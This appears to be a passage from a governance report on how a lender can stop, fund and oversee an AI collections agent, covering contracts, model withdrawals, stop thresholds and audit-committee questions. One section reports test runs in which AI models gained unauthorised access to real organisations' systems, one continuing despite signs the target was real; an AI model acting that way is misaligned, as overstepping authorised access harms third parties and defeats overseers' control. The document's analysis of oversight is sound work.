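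Some changes are too urgent for 60 days' notice. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after a suspension in the summer of 2026, it had added a new screening system that blocked more harmless coding requests than before and sent them to an older model. A collections agent would seldom trigger it, but a software company might have had two different models doing its work on the same day. A contract could exempt urgent safety fixes from the notice period and require the supplier to report them the day it makes them.

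The contract should also give the lender a right to see the supplier's logs. National Law Review recommends that the supplier commit to keeping the logs and documents needed for compliance and to cooperating with audits and regulators' inquiries. The lender's own ledger shows which loans changed, but the supplier may be the only one who knows which instructions and which version of the agent were running. The contract should also oblige the supplier to provide engineers to help trace wrong actions, reverse them and test the repair.

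Tucker Ellis advises setting fixed retention periods for all customer inputs and model outputs, and requiring the supplier to delete them where appropriate when the contract ends. It would also require the supplier to impose equivalent data protection duties on its subcontractors. This matters for the lender because it has no contract with the company that runs the language model. But the data can be deleted only after it has left the lender, which must take the supplier's word that this was done or pay for an audit.

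A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get all this. In that case, it should rely mainly on the blocks it controls itself and send the supplier only the borrower data the agent needs.

### When someone else withdraws the model

The lender may also lose the agent against its wishes. At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for all customers. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

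The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access as well. The government cited national security. Anthropic complied but disagreed, arguing that the reported method of bypassing the model's safeguards revealed nothing that other public models couldn't do. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days.

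Few companies could have become dependent on Fable 5 in three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working. An order against a model that businesses had used for a year would do far more damage. A customer would have no time to test a replacement, and an agent might lose its model halfway through changing a loan.

A supplier can also withdraw a model by choice. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, offered its users OpenAI's models. After the rocket and AI company SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice on 28 August 2026 that it would end the contract, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, and that the notice period, which came to 76 days, was the longest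 the contract provided for. OpenAI would not supply any new models during that period.

European customers in Cursor's position would get little help from the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, notes that EU rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off. According to Unless' *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), a blog post from an AI vendor, since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has also been able to restrict a general-purpose model or remove it from the market.

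The Cursor case is the closer match for the lender, which also reaches its language model through another company. If a competitor of the model's developer bought the lender's supplier, the lender could lose the model because of a sale it had no part in. The supplier also can't safely promise six months' access to a model if the developer may end supply on 76 days' notice. The lender should ask how much notice the supplier would get from the developer, and which replacement model the supplier has already tested with the lender's instructions.

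If a government orders a model stopped, no contract can keep it running. A second supplier might let the lender keep operating, at extra cost, but only if it uses a different model. Without such a supplier, the lender needs a fallback that can start the same day.

### The case against the red button

Daniel Popovski of the Governance Institute of Australia thinks talk of kill switches distracts from more important work. He wrote *AI kill switch no silver bullet* in response to the American bill on kill switches, and argues that companies should concentrate on what an agent has permission to do. He says they should give each agent only the data and tools its task requires, a principle called least privilege. Boards and executives should also approve a statement of authority for each agent, covering the decisions it may make, its limits, when it must refer a case to a person and what it must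 leave to people. He would keep the kill switch as a last resort.

January's fault supports his view. If the loan ledger can count offers that break policy, it can also refuse them. A fixed limit on extensions would have kept most of the bad terms out of the ledger without anyone having to notice the fault or be woken, although the agent could still have promised those terms in its messages. A kill switch would not help in what Meghji says may be the worst case, where a model makes slightly wrong or discriminatory decisions for months without anyone noticing.

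But limits can fail too, often because someone was wrong about what they covered. Free Press Journal's *Who Can Stop An AI-Driven Business Decision* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its models' cybersecurity skills and found that, across three incidents, models had gained unauthorised access to the working systems of three real organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. The organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

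Limits also cover only the errors that someone has foreseen. The lender's agent could offer valid plans to the wrong borrowers, or give one ethnic group the shorter of two permitted extensions, and the ledger would accept every one. The lender therefore needs both limits and the power to stop the agent. Limits reduce the number of faults and the harm each can do, and a burst of refused actions is a useful trigger for a halt.

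The same tests give a reason not to let the agent decide whether to stop. Anthropic reported that its most recent research model stopped when it recognised that a system was real. An older model continued in some runs despite signs that it had left the simulation, reasoning that the real organisation must be part of the exercise. The lender can't be sure how its own agent would behave, especially after a supplier changes the model.

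## How budgets decide whether a system can be stopped

Suppose that by June the lender has fixed what went wrong in January. Someone has the authority to stop the agent at every hour, the loan ledger can block it within a minute, and the supplier must suspend its service on request. One Monday morning, an alert suggests that some of the agent's offers may be wrong. The duty manager could halt the agent at once, but the lender let its human collectors go after buying it. If she halted it, nobody would answer the thousands of borrowers who will write in that day, some of them trying to move a payment due on Tuesday. So she leaves the agent running and asks for more evidence.

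An operator can have a working off switch and the authority to use it, but work for an employer that can't afford to stop the system. Other people put her in that position through their spending decisions, and most of them probably weren't thinking about the switch.

### What the lender has to pay for

A usable stop needs money for five things, which at many companies would come out of different budgets.

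| Item | What the money buys | An ordinary decision that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Software and staff that detect wrong offers | The technology department keeps logs for a week instead of three months to save on storage |
| Staff on call | At least five trained people with stop authority | A hiring freeze leaves a gap in the night rota |
| Fallback | People or simpler software to serve borrowers while the agent is off | The collections department doesn't replace collectors who resign |
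| Stop drills | Staff time, and the work the agent would have done | The head of collections postpones a drill until after the quarter ends, then postpones it again |
| Restoration | Engineers to find the fault, correct the loans and retest the agent | The project's budget ends on the day the agent goes live |

Each of these decisions saves money this year, is small enough for one manager to make alone, and can be made without mentioning the kill switch. The directors could approve the annual budget without noticing that the lender could no longer operate if it shut down its agent.

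In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though the share varies widely between workloads. Inference means running a finished or partly trained model to produce output. At that rate, for every $100 of computing OpenAI spends on running a monitored model, it spends about $20 more on monitoring.

OpenAI's 20% compute figure for safety monitoring applies to the inference it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the figure as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, but if OpenAI monitored only half of its inference, monitoring would use 10% of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not reveal what share it monitors.

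The lender's monitoring could be cheaper, since a short program can compare each offer with lending policy for almost nothing. But the lender would need a second model to check the first one's messages for misleading sentences. If the lender pays $30,000 a month to run its agent's model, the second model would cost roughly $72,000 a year, based on OpenAI's figure of 20%. In the afternoon fault, detecting the problem in 30 minutes instead of two hours saved $36,000, so the savings from two such faults a year would cover the cost.

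### How the fallback disappears

Fallback is usually the most expensive of the five items, and a company can lose it without anyone deciding to. Before it bought the agent, the lender employed 40 collectors at $60,000 each, or $2.4 million a year. The agent costs $700,000. The head of collections wrote a business case showing a saving of $1.7 million, and the finance department confirmed the arithmetic.

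But the collectors were also the only people who could do the agent's work while it was off. This fallback cost the lender nothing extra as long as they worked there full-time, so it had never appeared in a budget, and the business case left it out when it counted their salaries as a saving.

The same thing can happen without a business case. In an April 2026 survey, Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, found that 63% of customer service leaders were reducing frontline staff gradually as people left. If a quarter of the lender's collectors resigned each year and nobody replaced them, 40 would become 17 in three years. The lender would have reached that number without ever discussing whether 17 collectors were enough to cover for the agent.

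Some companies have found that they cut too many jobs. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would eliminate 45 customer service jobs because of an AI voice bot. The bank had expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, according to The Market Online, but calls went up. The Finance Sector Union, which fought the cuts, describes managers offering overtime and sending team leaders to answer phones in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The bank reversed the decision the following month and admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI driven job cuts admits error*.

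The bank was lucky to discover the mistake while the 45 employees could still choose to stay. A company that discovers the same mistake on the day it has to halt an agent will have nobody to call back.

Klarna, a Swedish company that lends to online shoppers, is closer to the lender's business. Finextra's *Klarna takes foot off AI gas as CEO acknowledges importance of human* reports that Klarna shrank from 5,000 employees to 3,800 in a year by not replacing people who left, and that its chief executive boasted that the company's AI assistant did the work of 700 employees. In May 2025 he acknowledged that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring freelance customer service staff but told Fortune (2025) that it was still "very much" putting AI first.

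Lost expertise can take a long time to recover. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that Ford brought in 350 veteran engineers over three years, some of them former employees, after paying too little attention to experience. The veterans train younger staff and correct Ford's AI tools, which it still uses heavily.

These companies rebuilt their teams because they were worried about quality or workload, not so that they could switch off an AI system. The cases show that managers can underestimate how much they still need people, which makes it likely that they also underestimate what they would need in a halt. The cases don't show how common the problem is. Only 20% of the 321 service leaders whom Gartner surveyed in October 2025 had reduced headcount, according to TechSpot. Gartner (2026) predicted in February that half of the companies that attributed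 job cuts to AI would rehire for similar work by 2027, but it also thought that most recent cuts had more to do with the wider economy.

### The stop threshold

On that Monday morning, the duty manager could mistakenly halt an agent that was working properly or leave a faulty one running. Which mistake is worse depends on the probability *p* that the fault is real, the cost *C* of stopping, and the harm *L* that stopping would avoid if the fault is real.

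If she stops the agent, the lender pays *C* whether or not there is a fault. If she lets it run, the lender pays nothing when the alarm is false and *L* when it is real, which averages *p* × *L*. Stopping is cheaper when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, or in other words when *p* is greater than *C* divided by *L*. That ratio is the stop threshold, how probable a fault must be before stopping costs less than continuing:

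p* = C / L

The afternoon fault caused 120 wrong actions an hour at $200 each. Over a full day, it would cost the lender $576,000, which is *L*. For *C*, suppose each of the agent's 28,800 daily actions is worth $10 to the lender, mainly because borrowers pay sooner. A one-day halt would then cost the lender $288,000 without a fallback, or $28,800 with a fallback that preserves 90% of the value.

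- Without a fallback, the threshold is $288,000 / $576,000, or 50%.
- With a fallback, it is $28,800 / $576,000, or 5%.

The duty manager should halt the agent if the chance of a fault is more than one in twenty and there is a fallback, but without a fallback she should wait until the chance reaches one in two. These thresholds don't depend on how long the halt lasts, provided that harm and lost work both build up at a steady rate.

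Now suppose the lender gets twelve such alerts a year, each 20% likely to be real. Without a fallback, 20% is below the threshold, so the cheapest policy is to keep running every time. On average, 2.4 of the alerts will be real, costing 2.4 × $576,000, or $1,382,400. Stopping for every alert would cost $3,456,000. With a fallback, 20% is above the threshold, so the lender should stop all twelve times, which would cost 12 × $28,800, or $345,600. The fallback therefore saves an average of $1,036,800 a year, which is the most the lender should pay for it annually.

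Suppose the lender had kept 12 of its 40 collectors, at $720,000 a year, and used simple software for routine reminders. Its saving would have fallen from $1.7 million to $980,000. But after subtracting the expected cost of alerts and faults, it would have been left with $634,400, which is $316,800 more than the $317,600 it would have had after dismissing all 40. This assumes that 12 people and some software can preserve 90% of the value, which the lender would have to test.

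The engineer on duty that January night had seen a dozen false alarms that month, so one alert in 13, or about 8%, was real. The fault produced 400 wrong offers an hour, which would cost $1,920,000 over a full day. If a halt without a fallback cost $288,000 a day, the threshold for halting was 15%. On these figures, leaving the alert until morning was cheaper on average, although the alert that night was real. With a fallback, the threshold would have been 1.5%, and the engineer should have halted the agent.

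But a halt at night probably costs less, because most borrowers are asleep and can wait for a reply. If it cost a third as much, the threshold would have been 5% even without a fallback. The lender could set a lower threshold for the night shift without spending anything.

### Where the calculation fails

The result depends heavily on the probability that an alert is real. The table varies only that probability and holds the other figures, including the twelve alerts, constant.

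| Chance that each alert is real | Cheapest policy without a fallback | Cheapest policy with a fallback | Yearly value of the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Continue, $138,240 | Continue, $138,240 | $0 |
| 10% | Continue, $691,200 | Stop, $345,600 | $345,600 |
| 20% | Continue, $1,382,400 | Stop, $345,600 | $1,036,800 |
| 60% | Stop, $3,456,000 | Stop, $345,600 | $3,110,400 |

If only 2% of alerts are real, the lender should ignore them with or without a fallback, and would do better to spend the money on monitoring that raises fewer false alarms. If 10% are real, twelve collectors would cost about twice what they were worth. Nobody knows the probability exactly, especially in the first months, so a board should ask to see the result for several values.

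The calculation also assumes that a false alarm keeps the agent off for a whole day. If staff could tell within half an hour whether an alert was real, a lender without a fallback could let the agent run during the check and halt it only for real faults. The fallback would then be worth about $631,000 a year, slightly less than the cost of the 12 collectors, so the lender might keep only ten.

Stopping a system may not prevent all of the harm. If queued messages still go out after a halt, and stopping prevents only three-quarters of the damage, the thresholds rise to 67% and 6.7%. Managers are therefore justified in waiting longer to stop a system when the switch works poorly.

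Averaging losses over many years can make a fault with a small chance of bankrupting the lender look acceptable, even though a bankrupt lender would have no later years in which to recover the loss. *L* includes only what the lender pays, so if borrowers suffer losses that the lender never compensates, the threshold will be too high from their point of view.

Managers also can't use the threshold as permission to break the law. Once Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies, the lender may have to suspend the agent however expensive that is. Before deploying the agent, the lender should find out whether it can afford to suspend it.

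### British rules on tolerable disruption

UK financial regulators require many firms to decide how long customers could go without a service, and then to spend what is needed to keep any outage within that limit.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Operational Resilience Instrument 2021* defines an important business service as one whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or threaten the financial system. For each such service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the "maximum tolerable level of disruption", which it must express as a length of time and can combine with other measures. The rules took effect in March 2022. Since 31 March 2025, according to the FCA's *Operational resilience*, firms have had to be able to remain within their tolerances and to keep making the investments this requires.

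The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks and insurers. Its *Operational resilience* (2021), since replaced by a newer version, made boards accountable for approving the list of important services and their tolerances for disruption. When a firm found that it would exceed a tolerance, the PRA considered board leadership essential to prioritising the investment needed.

If the lender were a British firm covered by these rules, its help for borrowers who can't pay would probably count as an important service. Its board might decide that these borrowers could safely wait eight hours for a reply. If engineers needed 24 hours to repair and retest the agent, the lender would have to fund a fallback that could start within eight. This would be true even if the lender rented the agent from a supplier, because the definition of an important service includes services that someone else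 provides on the firm's behalf.

A limit expressed only in hours of disruption could discourage managers from stopping a faulty system. A halt counts against the limit immediately, but an agent that sends everyone wrong terms may not, because it is still answering borrowers. The lender could add a second measure, such as the number of borrowers who receive wrong terms.

Managers may also be tempted to restart the agent before it is fully repaired to stay within the limit. Guidance in the FCA's *SYSC 15A.2 Operational resilience requirements* says this is usually appropriate only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks of waiting for a full repair. The FCA also expects firms to report any failure to meet a tolerance, so a lender that had quietly lost its fallback might have to explain this to the regulator after the first long halt.

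The rules apply to banks, insurers, payment companies and some other financial firms, so a small consumer lender may fall outside them. Its board could still set a tolerance, which would give managers a number to budget for.

### Spending cuts at the Texas City refinery

There is little evidence about how budgets affect whether AI systems can be stopped. The best evidence that spending cuts can weaken safeguards without the board noticing comes from older industries. One of the most thoroughly investigated cases is BP's former oil refinery in Texas City, Texas.

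On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level indicator showed the level falling when it was rising, and a separate alarm failed to sound. Liquid overflowed and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) attributes the explosion at a BP refinery partly to years of cost-cutting, first by the previous owner, Amoco, and then by BP. In 1999 BP's chief executive set a target of cutting cash costs by 25%, and the refinery came close to meeting it. It cut inspection staff, training courses and fire drills, among other things, and its central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. In late 2004, after three major accidents at the refinery that year, BP's refining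 executives asked for another 25% cut. The refinery's head argued that this was too deep, and got less than half of the money restored.

Workers at the refinery were familiar with the duty manager's problem. Weeks before the explosion, consultants it had hired heard many stories of staff reporting dangerous conditions that then persisted because "the unit cannot come down now". The consultants also noted that managers found it easier to avoid spending on equipment than on personal safety, since the consequences of neglecting equipment might come when someone else was in charge.

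Little of this reached BP's directors in a usable form. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that safety reports to senior executives and the board left out the refinery's three major accidents. BP relied mainly on injury rates, which were improving but mostly reflect slips, falls and similar accidents. The lender's compliance rate similarly hid the January fault.

BP also commissioned an independent review of its five American refineries, led by James Baker, a former secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) reported that BP combined data as it moved up the company, so the data that reached the head of the refining and marketing division no longer showed figures for individual refineries. It found a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked. BP had also failed to ensure that the refineries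 met its own standards on time, including those for critical alarms and emergency shutdown devices.

The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting had impaired safety at BP's Texas City refinery. Baker's panel thought BP had not always provided adequate resources, but it did not find enough information to say whether BP had intentionally withheld money from safety. The findings differ partly because the panel had instructions not to investigate the causes of the explosion. Both could be right, because a company can lose a safeguard through a series of ordinary savings that nobody intended as cuts to safety.

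The comparison with AI is strongest in how the losses happened. At Texas City, as in the lender's business case, the savings were immediate and easy to count, while the damage was delayed and hard to see from the boardroom. The technologies are less alike. The lender's agent is unlikely to kill anyone, and an engineer can often repair software far faster than a refinery can replace its equipment. A refinery's pipes also corrode over decades, whereas a lender can lose its collectors in a few months.

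The Texas City refinery explosion shows that budget cuts can weaken safeguards without the board noticing, but not how often this happens. It is a single case, studied because it ended in disaster. Other refineries may have made similar cuts without an explosion and so never been investigated as closely.

### When a fallback is a waste of money

There is a good case against paying people to stand by. If the lender's 12 collectors only waited for the agent to fail, they would cost $720,000 a year for at most 12 days of work, or at least $60,000 per day worked. They would also lose their skills. The lender might do more for borrowers by spending the money on better limits and monitoring to reduce faults and false alerts.

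Many systems don't merit a separate fallback. If the lender halted the agent that books its meeting rooms, employees would book their own rooms for a few days. If it halted a tool that drafts marketing emails, somebody would write the emails or send them later. Stopping these systems causes so little disruption that the threshold for doing so is already low. The British rules similarly cover only important services, and the PRA describes its aim as a "proportionate minimum standard".

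For the collections agent, the objection is a stronger argument against keeping idle staff than against fallbacks in general. Duffus and May suggest several alternatives to manual processing, including fixed rules, a reduced version of the service and a different system. The lender could keep an old program that offers every borrower the same two-week extension, which would be crude but adequate for most borrowers for a day.

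The lender could also give the 12 collectors regular work, which would keep them in practice. They could handle the borrowers whose problems are too complicated for the agent, and take over the most urgent routine cases during a halt. If their regular work were worth $500,000 a year, the net cost of the fallback would be $220,000, and it would pay for itself even if only 10% of alerts were real.

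Klarna has tested another option, using remote customer service staff in what its chief executive called an "Uber-type of setup". People who work only when needed cost less than a permanent team. But if a widely used language model failed, many companies might call on the same people at the same time. The lender's new recruits would also need access to its loan system and training in its lending rules.

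When every fallback would cost more than it is worth, the board can accept that the system will sometimes keep running while staff investigate a possible fault, provided the likely harm is small. If the harm could be serious, the company should give the system less to do or not deploy it.

### Conditions a board can attach to funding

Directors have the most influence before they approve the money for an AI system. Once the lender has dismissed its collectors, a board that wants a fallback has to pay to hire and train new ones. It could instead approve the agent on these conditions:

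- The business case gives the cost of a one-day halt with and without a fallback, the two thresholds, and the expected yearly cost of faults. The finance department checks these figures along with the savings.
- Monitoring, on-call staff, fallback, drills and restoration share one budget, and the head of collections cannot move money out of it.
- The lender releases the money in stages. The agent starts with a tenth of the borrowers, and takes on more only after staff have halted it and served those borrowers for a day without it.
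- The number of trained collectors may not fall below a fixed minimum, whether through redundancies or unfilled vacancies, unless the head of risk has reviewed the effect in writing.
- Managers report yearly on what they spent on each of the five items, separately for every important AI system.

The fourth condition addresses a failure at Texas City. According to the Chemical Safety Board, BP did not formally review how cost cuts would affect safety before making them. The fifth condition prevents one system's figures from being hidden in a total, as the refineries' figures were. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel went further and recommended an independent monitor who would report to BP's board every year for at least five years. The lender could assign that job to internal audit.

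These conditions have drawbacks. Starting with a tenth of the borrowers delays most of the savings, perhaps by several months. A fixed minimum can also stay in place after it is no longer needed, so the board should review it each year and lower it if drills show that fewer people can cope. Managers who want the agent approved may also underestimate the cost of a halt. The lender could discourage this by basing the bonus of the head of collections on the savings left after paying for the fallback and any faults.

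## What audit committees ask about stopping AI systems

After the lender's directors attach conditions to an AI agent's budget, they have to ask whether managers followed them. Accounting firms, law firms, government agencies and directors' associations publish questions for boards to ask about AI, but most of their lists have no questions about stopping a system.

### What the published lists cover

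Deloitte's *Artificial intelligence*, in NACD's outlook for 2024, listed five questions for audit committees, mostly about where the company used AI and whether its processes were keeping up. At the time, business AI mostly produced text and predictions that staff could ignore, so there was less reason to ask about stopping it.

Newer lists deal with agents, and many cover the same subjects. Questions about where the company uses AI and who is accountable for it appear in the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026), Governance Institute of Australia's *Agentic AI Governance and Oversight* (2026) and KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026). Garaca Djurdjevic (2025), in *Decoding agentic AI for time-poor directors*, also suggests that directors ask whether they know enough themselves.

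Other lists have a narrower purpose. McKinsey's *The board’s role in managing emerging AI risks* records a panel discussion held with NACD, in which the director Manjula Talreja suggested asking executives about costs, growth and the use of people. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cybersecurity agency, wrote questions about attackers who use AI. EY's *How should boards respond when their AI has a ‘heartbeat’* (2026) lists five controls that managers should demonstrate within 90 days, but no questions to ask them. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains a law firm's checklist for Australian directors.

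| List | Entries | The closest it comes to stopping a system |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 4 | Where the company uses people |
| Deloitte | 5 | Whether the company updates its processes often enough |
| Garaca Djurdjevic | 7 | What limits, audits and independent checks exist |
| Governance Institute of Australia | 14 | Whether the company has the expertise to deal with a failed agent |
| AICD | 16 | Which controls manage the risks of agents |
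| PwC | 19 | What causes managers to report an incident to the board |
| Australian Signals Directorate | 4 | Whether the business could keep operating during a cyberattack |
| Meghji | 3 | What happens in the first hour after managers notice abnormal behaviour |
| KPMG | 13 | How the company can override AI systems or shut them down |
| EY | 5 | A kill switch, ways to undo changes and a rehearsed incident plan |
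| Evans and colleagues | About 20 | Whether the company can shut down an agent immediately |

Of the eleven lists, only those from KPMG, EY and the law firm deal directly with stopping AI systems. Meghji comes close, warning bank directors not to accept "we'd turn it off" as an answer. None of the 69 entries in the other seven lists is about stopping the company's own AI. Five of the eleven lists are Australian, so these counts may not be typical of lists elsewhere. NACD also published five questions for audit committees about AI agents in *Rebuilding AI Governance to Oversee Agents* (Bernhardt, 2026), but only for its members.

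Some documents leave stopping out of their board questions but discuss it elsewhere. The Governance Institute of Australia recommends kill switches, and its readiness checklist also mentions dead man's switches, which halt a system unless someone keeps confirming that it may continue. The institute may have left both out of its board questions on purpose, since Popovski, who works there, regards a kill switch as a last resort. But a director who took only those questions to a meeting wouldn't ask about stopping.

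None of the eleven lists includes a question about how long it took to stop a system the last time, who would bear the cost of stopping one, whether anyone had refused to pay for safeguards, or who approves a restart.

In late 2025 Australia's financial regulator, APRA, reviewed AI at a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees (APRA, 2026). It found that boards relied too much on suppliers' presentations, and that few of the firms had tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI supplier. APRA expects boards to oversee clearly defined triggers for acting when AI doesn't work as expected. It also expects a credible fallback wherever AI supports critical operations.

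### Ten questions and how to judge the answers

The questions below are in the order a committee would use them, with sample answers about the lender's collections agent.

| Question | A sound answer | An evasive answer | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which systems can act without approval? | A dated list that includes suppliers' products and names an owner for each | "There's always a human in the loop." | How many suggestions did that person reject last month? |
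| 2. What is the worst it could do in an hour? | "1,200 wrong actions, at about $200 each." | "That's extremely unlikely." | What prevents it from doing more? |
| 3. Who can stop it tonight? | The names of tonight's duty manager and deputy | "The technology team watches it around the clock." | Can the duty manager do it without calling anyone? |
| 4. What keeps running afterwards? | Queued messages and helper agents, and how staff halt each | "Everything stops." | After the last halt, when did the last message go out? |
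| 5. When did we last stop it, and how long did that take? | The date, the minutes each stage took, and what went wrong | "We test it regularly." | Was it a busy hour, and did staff know in advance? |
| 6. What does the business do meanwhile? | Who takes over, how soon, and how much of the work they can do | "Staff would step in." | Which staff, and when did they last do it? |
| 7. What would a stop cost, and who bears that cost? | The cost per day, with and without the fallback, and whose budget pays | "Safety always comes first." | Would anyone miss a target because of it? |
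| 8. What can the supplier prevent us from doing? | Which steps need the supplier, and what staff do if it doesn't respond | "They're a trusted partner." | Has anyone called their emergency line at night? |
| 9. Which funding request did the company refuse? | The request, its cost, who refused it and what risk remains | "We have the resources we need." | What did you decide not to ask for? |
| 10. Who approves the restart? | A named person outside the department that uses the system | "The team restarts it once it's stable." | Who approved the last restart, and on what grounds? |

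Audit committees ask about human approval to find out whether managers know what their systems can do. Approval can be a formality, so AB magazine, published by the accountants' association ACCA, suggests asking how many decisions the AI makes each day, how many a person reviews, and what happens when there are too many to review. An employee who approves 400 repayment plans an hour would get through about 56,000 in a month. If the employee rejected none, the system would in effect be acting without approval.

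An audit committee can ask what would happen in the system's worst hour to find out whether anyone has worked out how much damage it could do before a person intervened. A manager who replies that a serious fault is unlikely hasn't said how bad one could be.

Because the third question includes the word "tonight", the answer should name a person. AB magazine argues that someone senior should be responsible for the whole system and have the authority to use the kill switch. That person may be asleep when a fault begins, so the committee also needs to know who is on duty at night. Evans and colleagues add that people without specialised technical knowledge should be able to stop an agent.

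The fourth question tests whether managers have looked beyond the agent's main program. If they answer "everything stops," they are probably wrong about any agent that queues its messages.

If a committee has time for only one question, it should ask when the company last stopped the system and how long that took. A truthful answer will show whether managers have used the kill switch or can only describe it. An answer that includes a problem can be more reassuring than a perfect result. For example, the technology chief might say the halt took 40 minutes because the duty manager's password had expired, and that staff now check passwords every month.

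The sixth and seventh questions are about whether the company could afford to use the switch. The answers largely determine the stop threshold. The committee should also hear which department's budget would cover the cost.

When the committee asks about the supplier, the lender's own managers should answer. The supplier will probably describe how quickly it can halt the agent, but the committee needs to know what the lender could do if the supplier didn't respond.

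The ninth question checks whether the committee hears about safeguards the company has decided not to buy, and it may be uncomfortable to answer with the finance chief in the room. The refusal may have been reasonable. For example, the technology chief might have asked for $72,000 a year for a second model to check the agent's messages, and the finance chief might have suggested that staff read a sample of 200 a day instead. Once the committee knows about the decision, it can judge whether it accepts the remaining risk. The follow-up is necessary because managers who expect a refusal often don't ask for the money.

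The last question tests whether the person who decides that the agent is safe would benefit from restarting it early.

Sound answers usually contain a name, date or number that someone else could check, while evasive ones tend to describe a policy, a plan or the supplier's reputation, and may also report how busy the system is. Bernhardt says that governance designed for simple tools measures activity, such as how many queries a system handled, rather than what changed in the organisation as a result. AB magazine also warns that "continuous monitoring" is not real oversight if nobody has specified when a person must step in.

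In AICD's *A practical guide to AI fluency for emerging directors*, an adviser, Boiciuc, says directors need to know enough to "recognise a weak answer". A speaker's confidence or nervousness is not a reliable sign of whether an answer is right. "I don't know, but I'll find out by Friday" is a good answer the first time a question is asked. For important systems, the committee should also see the documents and test results that support the answers.

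### Choosing which systems to ask about

A committee can't ask all ten questions about every system. SEEK, an Australian job site, runs about 50 AI services, according to the Governance Institute of Australia. If the lender had 30, asking ten questions about each would take 25 hours at five minutes a question.

Managers can answer the first two questions in writing for every system, so that the committee discusses the other eight only for the systems that could do the most harm. Managers estimate the cost of a system's worst hour by multiplying the most actions it could take in that hour by the most that a typical wrong action would cost.

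| System | Acts without approval? | Most actions in an hour | Cost of each if wrong | Worst hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays out approved loans | Yes | 40 | $15,000 | $600,000 |
| Collections agent | Yes | 1,200 | $200 | $240,000 |
| Model that suggests credit limits | In effect, since staff approve 400 an hour | 400 | $300 | $120,000 |
| Agent that books meeting rooms | Yes | 30 | $10 | $300 |
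| Tool that drafts marketing emails | No | 0 | None | $0 |

A committee that looked only for fast systems would miss the payout agent, which is 30 times slower than the collections agent but could lose two and a half times as much in an hour.

If the committee set its limit at $100,000 and none of the other 25 systems exceeded it, three systems would need the full set of questions. Eight questions about one system would take 40 minutes, so the committee could cover one system at each of three quarterly meetings and use the fourth to review the list. Managers and internal audit would be responsible for the other 25.

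However, financial loss alone is not an adequate measure of a system's risk. If a model wrongly refused two applicants an hour because of their ethnicity, it would cost the lender little per hour, but the refusals would be illegal and might continue for months. PwC suggests ranking systems by their use of sensitive data, their exposure to people outside the company and how sensitive regulators are to them, as well as by their business impact and autonomy. The lender could add to its list any system that makes legally regulated decisions about people, however little money it could lose in its worst hour.

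The ranking is also unreliable if the inventory is incomplete. AICD reports a late-2025 survey of 419 Australian directors, executives and other decision-makers, in which about a third of organisations said they used at least one AI agent. Others may have agents without knowing it, because suppliers add AI to existing products, sometimes without clearly saying so. AICD advises directors to listen for words such as "algorithm", "predictive analytics" and "process automation", which can indicate AI that managers haven't listed. Meghji thinks a bank should be able to produce its full inventory within a week, and that if managers are "still cataloging", the unfinished inventory is the directors' biggest risk.

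Managers have an incentive to underestimate the worst hour, since a low figure keeps their system off the agenda. The lender's risk specialists should therefore check the estimates and revise them when a system changes. Evans and colleagues recommend reassessing an agent whenever there is a material change in how independently it acts, which systems and data it can reach, or where it operates. If the meeting-room agent could also book and pay for hotels, its worst hour might rise from $300 to many thousands of dollars.

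### From "we have a kill switch" to an untested fallback

At its July meeting, the lender's audit committee turns to the AI collections agent. The chair, a retired accountant with no technical background, asks the technology chief what would happen if the agent went wrong that night.

When management says it has a kill switch for an AI system, an audit committee member might ask who can use it and when someone last did. Management might answer that the duty manager and her deputy can use it, and that it was last used in May, when the system was off within a minute.

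These are good answers, with names, a date and a time, and many committees would move on. The chair asks what time of day the test was and how long the agent stayed off. He answers that it was at six on a Sunday morning and that they turned the agent back on after ten minutes. Three borrowers wrote in during those ten minutes.

"Suppose it had to stay off all day tomorrow," she says. "Who would answer the borrowers?"

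"We'd go back to the old program. It gives everybody an extra two weeks."

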